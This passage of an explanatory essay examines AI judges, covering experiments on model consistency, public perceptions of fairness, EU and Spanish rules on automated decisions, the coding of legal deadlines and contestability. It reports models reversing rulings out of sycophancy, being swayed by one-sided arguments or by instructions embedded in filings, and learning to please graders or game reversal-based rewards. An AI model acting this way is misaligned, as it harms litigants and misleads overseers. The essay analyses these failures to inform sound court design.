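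Suttle and Lillis also tested what happens when a model is given only one side's argument. They asked each model to decide on the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the party it had ruled against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%, but DeepSeek Reasoner did so in 74% and one version of Qwen3-32B in 93%. A judge in a default case is in roughly the same position, reading the creditor's claim and nothing from the debtor. A model that is easily swayed by one side's argument would be a poor check on unfounded claims in these cases.

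Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision much more often when the conversation included that earlier decision, doing so in 55% of cases. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A losing party might therefore win just by asking the same model to reconsider. Any text in a party's submissions can also sway a model judge if the model treats it as an instruction.

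Models can also be consistent and still misread the law. Some American judges have asked chatbots how ordinary people would understand a legal term. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers with people's answers to similar questions and found at best a moderate correlation. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reports that three models scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test in the Polish appeal chamber's exam, where the committee expected more than 90%. Examiners said that one model's written judgment would have been disqualified. These were older models, but they also had to find the relevant law themselves, whereas Posner and Saran gave their models the law and both sides' arguments.

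### What people think of a robot judge

A court also needs people to accept its decisions, and psychological research suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked a large sample of Americans to rate the fairness of decisions by humans and algorithms. They introduce the subject by saying that Estonia was piloting AI adjudication of small claims, and cite a Wired article that the Estonian government had corrected earlier that year.

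Chen and colleagues had each participant read one of three stories about a man named John Smith. John seeks either a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says has a smudged lens, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and he loses in all three. The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. In hearings before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. When the reasoning was easy to follow, the decision came from a flowchart that John could check.

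People rated human proceedings as fairer than algorithmic ones, a difference Chen and colleagues call the "human-AI fairness gap". A hearing and understandable reasoning each raised the ratings of both humans and algorithms. An algorithm that offered these could score about as well as a human who didn't, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting".

The comparison is uneven, because a human judge who also held a hearing would score higher still, but it may be the realistic one for small claims. Many people now get a decision from a human who reads the file and never meets them, and a court could afford to let a machine listen to everyone. The study can't show whether people would still value such a hearing after trying one, because the participants only read that the algorithm could judge John's credibility and emotions from what he said, and they had no way to check.

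Chen and colleagues also looked at why people preferred human judges. The gap seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on whether the judge understood John or let him have his say. The stories described both kinds of judge as highly accurate, so some participants evidently didn't believe that of the algorithm. If so, publishing good evidence of accuracy might do more to close the gap than making the machine seem kinder. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, and it can't prove what caused the ratings.

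Later work has also found resistance to AI judges. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, in which people saw AI judges as riskier and less acceptable than human ones. Members of racial and ethnic minorities viewed AI judges more favourably than the majority did, perhaps because they had less faith in human judges. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), participants rated the fairness of AI at 2.92 out of 5 on average, just below the midpoint. They were slightly more positive about using it for legal advice or mediation, where nobody has to accept the result.

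Older research was more mixed. The 2021 review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* includes findings that people considered automated decisions fairer than human ones in high-stakes health and justice cases. It also describes evidence that human oversight made algorithms seem fairer, but still less fair than a human deciding alone, which is a little discouraging for courts that rely on human sign-off to win people's trust.

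### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right result

These ratings don't measure whether a decision was correct. Chen and colleagues never told their participants whether the camera lens really had a smudge, so participants couldn't judge the decision on its correctness. A polite hearing could raise a judge's fairness score even if the judge's decisions were wrong.

Surveys of real users have the same limitation and some others. In the 2024/25 survey of users of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, 80% of those who replied said it had treated them fairly, although only 51% said it had handled their dispute in a timely way. But only about 4% of the people invited to take the survey replied. If only half of the others felt fairly treated, the figure for everyone invited would be 51%. Applicants made up 71% of those who replied and respondents to claims only 20%, so the result mostly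 reflects the views of people who chose to use the tribunal.

The tribunal invited survey responses from people whose disputes had ended in withdrawal, during case management or by default, and from people still waiting for a final decision. It therefore asked most people with contested cases, before they knew who had won, whether they had been treated fairly. This keeps the joy of winning from affecting their answers, but the 80% figure is therefore little evidence about the tribunal's final decisions.

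Chen and colleagues expect the fairness gap to shrink if algorithms prove more accurate than judges, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in laboratory studies people sometimes predict as well as an algorithm and sometimes do worse. Some of those studies overstate how well people do, because participants get a short list of relevant facts instead of the messy file that a judge has to read. Bail is also one of the few areas where anyone can check a prediction, because the court sees whether the defendant returns. Nobody learns afterwards whether a garage customer approved a 900-dollar repair, so to measure accuracy in such cases, a court has to invent cases with known answers or pay experts to decide real ones again.

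### Real parties and later cases

The federal judges in these experiments had less than an hour, no clerks and no real parties before them. They might have been more careful if their decision had cost someone half a million dollars. Real stakes wouldn't improve a model's work, so the experiments may understate how well judges perform compared with models. The files were also unusually tidy, with competent arguments from both sides and no missing receipts or wrong categories on forms.

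The advocates in Suttle and Lillis's study wrote their arguments without trying them out, but a real litigant who knew which model a court used could test a submission on it many times before filing. If each new wording of a weak case had a 5% chance of changing the model's decision, a party who tried 50 independent versions would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that worked. Nobody can test drafts on a human judge like this. Courts could keep their choice of model secret or rotate several models, but parties would then know less about what was judging them. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator works with a human who can catch such tricks, but only if that person reads the file.

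The effects on the law itself would take years to appear, but the car accident case gives a hint of what they might be. When Klerman and Spamann tested their judges in 2017 and 2018, Kansas still capped damages for pain and suffering, so the judges who avoided the cap departed from Kansas law at the time. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial.

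GPT-5 applied the cap every time the materials called for it. A court of such models might still have struck down the cap eventually if someone had argued that it was unconstitutional, which no one in the experiment did. But people will pay to challenge a settled rule only if they think it is wrong, and lawyers often get that idea from judges who visibly struggle to apply the rule.

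## Laws and specifications for automated decisions

Laws about automated decisions mostly rely on words such as "solely", "suitable" and "meaningful", rather than on numbers like the damages cap that GPT-5 applied consistently. Developers have to work out what each word requires of a program.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

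The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid, since an employee could approve each result with a click, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the ruling, after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

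The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision if banks drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If SCHUFA had been right that it decided nothing, it would not have owed OQ a full explanation. The bank could not have given her one either, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

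Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that this conclusion depends on a finding of fact about how banks behave, which a developer can measure. For example, a bank might refuse 970 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores. If it hides the scores of a random group of these applicants and its staff still refuse 600 in every 1,000, the scores are changing the result for at least 370 in every 1,000.

The court did not say what percentage counts as "strongly", so this measurement wouldn't settle every case. The ruling also doesn't say whether a draft judgment counts as a decision when the judge nearly always signs it. The court's worry about people getting around Article 22 applies here too. But the case involved a score that one company passed to another, whereas a court that runs its own drafting software may be able to explain it.

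### The AI Act and its delayed start

The EU's AI Act also covers tools that leave the decision to a judge. Its high-risk class includes AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, and AI used similarly in arbitration and other alternatives to court. The 2024 text exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks. It also exempts certain tools that detect departures from past decisions, if they aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A deviation warning like the one in Jiangsu might fall outside the high-risk class if it appeared only after the judge had decided. Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, noted in August that the European Commission's guidance on classifying such systems was still a draft.

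The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the start of the high-risk rules for this class of system until 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If courts count as public authorities here, a court that installs a drafting tool in 2026 and makes no significant design changes could have almost four years before the rules apply.

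Developers who want to start testing now have few published standards to test against. Systems that meet the EU's harmonised technical standards are presumed to comply with the AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management. Developers can still test some of the Act's requirements directly, such as whether a system keeps logs and lets a judge override its output, but testing whether judges will feel free to override it is much harder.

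Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation decides "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it still applies when a human signs the decision. A court could check that its explanations name the tool and describe what the judge changed, but the Act doesn't define a decision's "main elements". Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start 16 months later, so people may not be able to use the right before then.

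The Act may also not cover some of the most harmful systems. One of its introductory recitals excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging formula would probably have fallen outside the Act for that reason, and Germany's payment orders might too. The boundary isn't clear, because the 2026 regulation lists expert systems among the types of AI that outside assessors may examine.

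### Spain's line between automated and assisted acts

Spain regulates court software according to the kind of act it performs. Royal Decree-law 6/2023 (BOE, 2023) allows software to act without human involvement in each case only for routine steps and simple rulings that require no legal interpretation, such as numbering pages, issuing copies and declaring a judgment final. In *Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas*, Julià Pijoan (2026) argues that these automated acts use only fixed rules translated into executable code, not AI.

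Software may also draft more complex documents, which the decree calls assisted acts. A draft has no legal force until a judge or another competent official validates the final text. China's 2022 guidance also reserves decisions for judges, but the Spanish decree adds requirements that a developer can test:

- Staff must be able to identify, trace and justify every automated act.
- They must also be able to reverse it, and to do the same thing without automation.
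- A draft may appear only when the user asks for one, and the user must be able to change all of it.
- The decision criteria must be public and objective.

A tester could pick 100 automated acts at random and try to trace and undo each one. But the decree allows but doesn't require a state committee to audit the source code. It also doesn't expressly require courts to tell the parties that an act was automated, the same omission as in Estonia's payment orders.

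It is also hard to say which acts require no legal interpretation. Software can declare a judgment final by checking that the time for an appeal has run out. But if the losing party says she never received the judgment, someone has to decide whether that time ever started.

### Turning "a reasonable time to respond" into code

Suppose a statute promises defendants "a reasonable time to respond". Programmers have to choose when that time starts, as the earlier example of the woman in hospital showed, and which days count. A fourteen-day limit that starts when a defendant opens her notice on Thursday 10 December 2026 ends on 24 December if every day counts. If only working days count, and the court closes only at weekends and on Christmas Day, it ends on 31 December.

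The Spanish decree has rules on several such questions. People can file documents electronically at any hour, and a document filed on a non-working day counts as arriving in the first hour of the next working day. The official time is the time shown on the court's electronic site. If the system breaks down unexpectedly, the court should tell users where possible, and announce any extension of deadlines about to expire.

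A court could write down its choices like this:

| Choice | Possible rule | Who should decide | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 working days | Legislature | A notice opened on 10 December gives until 31 December |
| Start | When the defendant opens the notice, or ten days after delivery if she doesn't | Legislature | An unopened notice starts the clock on the tenth day |
| Returned notice | Stop the clock and try another address | Court's rule-making body | A returned letter never leads to a default order |
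| Breakdown | One more working day if the site fails on the last day | Court's rule-making body | A failure at 11 p.m. moves the deadline |
| Late reply with a reason | A person considers the reason | Judge | A hospital letter goes to a judge and doesn't trigger an automatic rejection |
| Storage of dates | Any format that preserves the official time | Programmer | A reply sent from another time zone gets the correct time |

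Only the last choice is purely technical. The others make it easier for one side to win, so people with authority to make rules for both sides should decide them. If a software company decides that a time limit starts after ten days even if the notice is unopened, it has in effect changed the law without anyone voting on it.

In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) propose sorting legal requirements into normative, doctrinal, evidential and technical ones, then turning them into design obligations that developers can test. For a response deadline, the normative requirement is that defendants can be heard, and the doctrinal one is what the statute and case law say about time. The evidential requirement concerns proof of delivery, and the technical one the clock. This sorting would help a court notice if it had tested the clock thoroughly but never asked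 how it would know that a notice had arrived.

Linna and Linna also point out that software has to apply the version of the law in force at the relevant time. Suppose the court extends its deadline from 14 to 21 calendar days on 1 March 2027. A defendant who received her notice on 25 February has until 11 March under the old rule and 18 March under the new one. If the programmers simply replace 14 with 21, they have decided that the change covers cases already under way, which may be fair but isn't their decision to make.

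People outside the project should be able to find out about such changes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) recommends public rulebooks and stable logs of changes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Caputo would also require a new legal process when an update effectively amends the rule the system applies.

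A court could find such updates by running the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past cases. If 200 results change, that is only 2%, but all 200 might involve people who would now lose by default. The court should therefore check which results changed as well as how many.

Caputo also proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This would encourage agencies to carry out useful audits. But they would need the right standards, because many unfounded default orders would pass an audit that checked only whether notices went out on time.

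### What it takes to overturn a decision

Even if a court publishes its rules, a losing party needs evidence that the result in her case is wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what kinds of evidence should be enough to overturn an algorithm's decision. Their main example is a lender that wants to lend only to people who will repay. It can't know in advance who will, so it uses a model to estimate the probability of repayment from an applicant's data, and lends if the estimate is above a chosen threshold.

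They define four levels of contestability, which this table lists from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision was wrong about her: she would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true data put her on the other side of the threshold | Corrected data, or disagreement among equally good models |
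| Somewhere contestability | The model decides some similar case wrongly | Counterfactual explanations, Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some similar case | LIME |

Common explanation methods reach only the lower two levels, even when people have correct intuitions about how a good model should behave. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the result. Suppose the lender refuses a woman who earns 30,000 euros but would have accepted her if she earned 30,100. If people this similar should get the same answer, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the decision to lend at 30,100 euros rather than the refusal.

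LIME, another method, approximates the model with a simple weighted sum for cases close to hers. The weights may suggest that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, which sounds like a mistake. The model's estimates for some similar applicants may well be wrong, but correcting them might not lift hers above the threshold. The third method, Anchors, finds a few facts that almost always produce the same result in similar cases. If those facts are a bad reason for refusing a loan, the model is probably misjudging somebody, though not necessarily her.

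Freiesleben and colleagues identify better evidence. An applicant can show that the lender used wrong data and that the correct data would reverse the result, so the researchers recommend letting people see their data and run the model with other values. The washing machine buyer could have won this way by entering her delivery date. Someone challenging a decision can also offer facts that the model did not use, as when a student accused of cheating produces her early drafts.

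The remaining kind of evidence comes from training many models by the same process, so that they perform about equally well. Suppose 60 of 100 such models would refuse the loan and 40 would grant it. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so the lender had at least a 40% chance of choosing a model that gets this case wrong. A court could similarly give a case to several equally accurate AI judges. But their agreement would not prove them right, because they could all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

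Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to such evidence. They acknowledge that providing it could be expensive and could reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice weighed the objection about trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

Their framework also assumes that the decision-maker wants to get the facts right and will accept good evidence, but an agency that profits from its errors may not. The framework tests decisions against the decision-maker's own principles, so it doesn't cover challenges to the principles themselves. A Robodebt recipient could have used payslips to correct the income figure used for her, but she needed a court ruling on the law to end the use of the averaging formula for everyone.

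### Written principles and the grader

A developer can give a language model principles in ordinary language, such as "give both sides an equal chance to be heard", by putting them in the model's instructions. The developer can also have a person or a second model grade the model's answers against the principles, then train the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model learns from the grades, a principle affects its training only as far as the grader can tell whether an answer follows it.

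AI companies already write such principles for their own models, sometimes calling them constitutions. Abiri objects that these rules have no recognised public author, and that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". A court that adopts a commercial model also takes on whatever its maker trained into it, so the objection matters even if the court writes good instructions. But public authorship does not guarantee lawful rules, since an elected government ran the unlawful Robodebt scheme.

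Courts might be tempted to grade AI judges by the courts' own statistics. Suppose a court rewards an AI judge for having few decisions reversed, and appeal judges are always right. In one case, the AI judge estimates a 70% chance that the claimant is right. The other side is an insurer. Insurers appeal against 90% of the decisions they lose, while claimants appeal against only 5%.

- If the model rules for the claimant, the chance of a reversal is 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%.
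- If it rules for the insurer, the chance is 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5%.

The reward favours ruling for the insurer, although the claimant is probably right. Ruling for the claimant would earn the model more reward only if it was about 95% sure the claimant was right. The model could also learn to base its decisions on findings of fact, because reviewing courts seldom overturn those. Both habits would reduce reversals, so neither would show up as bias in the reversal statistics.

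Rewarding a model for the parties' satisfaction could also lead it to split every claim in half. Suppose winners rate the court 5 out of 5 and losers rate it 1, for an average of 3, while parties who each get half of what they wanted rate it 3.5. Splitting every claim would then raise the model's score, but a tenant with a clear right to her whole 900-dollar deposit would get only 450.

Training can teach models to please whoever grades them. Models trained on human ratings tend to flatter their users, and Suttle and Lillis blamed this tendency for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversing so many of its earlier decisions. Trained models also sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the task properly.

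This evidence is about models, not courts, but it suggests that a model judge might learn what its reviewer wants, much as Kleros's jurors have reason to guess how other jurors will vote.

A court could test for this by giving a model the same file several times and changing only a note about the reviewer, such as one describing the reviewer as sympathetic to insurers. The result should stay the same. The note must not mention any binding rulings, because a lower court is supposed to follow those. The court could also keep reversals out of the reward and grade the model on a random sample of cases that independent judges have decided without seeing the model's answer.

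### Fixed rules and open standards

A fixed rule, such as fourteen days to respond, gives every defendant the same time and lets an auditor check thousands of cases in seconds. But it treats a defendant in hospital the same as one who ignored the letter. People can also work around fixed rules. For example, a German lender that wants to use the Mahnverfahren, the country's payment order procedure, can set its interest rate just below the procedure's limit.

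An open standard, such as "a reasonable time in the circumstances", can cover a hospital stay and many other problems that nobody foresaw, but it is much harder to audit. If one judge grants an extra three weeks and another refuses, somebody has to read both files to find out whether the difference came from the cases or only from the judges. An open standard can also make favouritism easier to hide, because a judge can give a plausible reason for almost any result.

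Linna and Linna conclude that current techniques help with narrow tasks but fall short where the law requires discretion, and they recommend automating simple cases first. They did not test any model's performance. GPT-5's perfect score under South Dakota's open standard suggests that newer models can apply some standards consistently, though the case's designers had already decided which answer was right.

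Many systems could combine the two approaches. Software would give everyone at least fourteen days, and a judge would decide whether to allow more. The court would publish the reasons for these extensions without naming anyone. If judges granted extra time to 48 of the first 50 people who had been in hospital, the rule-making body could make that extension automatic.

The court would still have to find the people who need an exception, since someone in hospital may not know she can ask for more time. Court staff could phone a random sample of defendants who haven't replied before the court issues default orders, instead of only auditing the orders afterwards.
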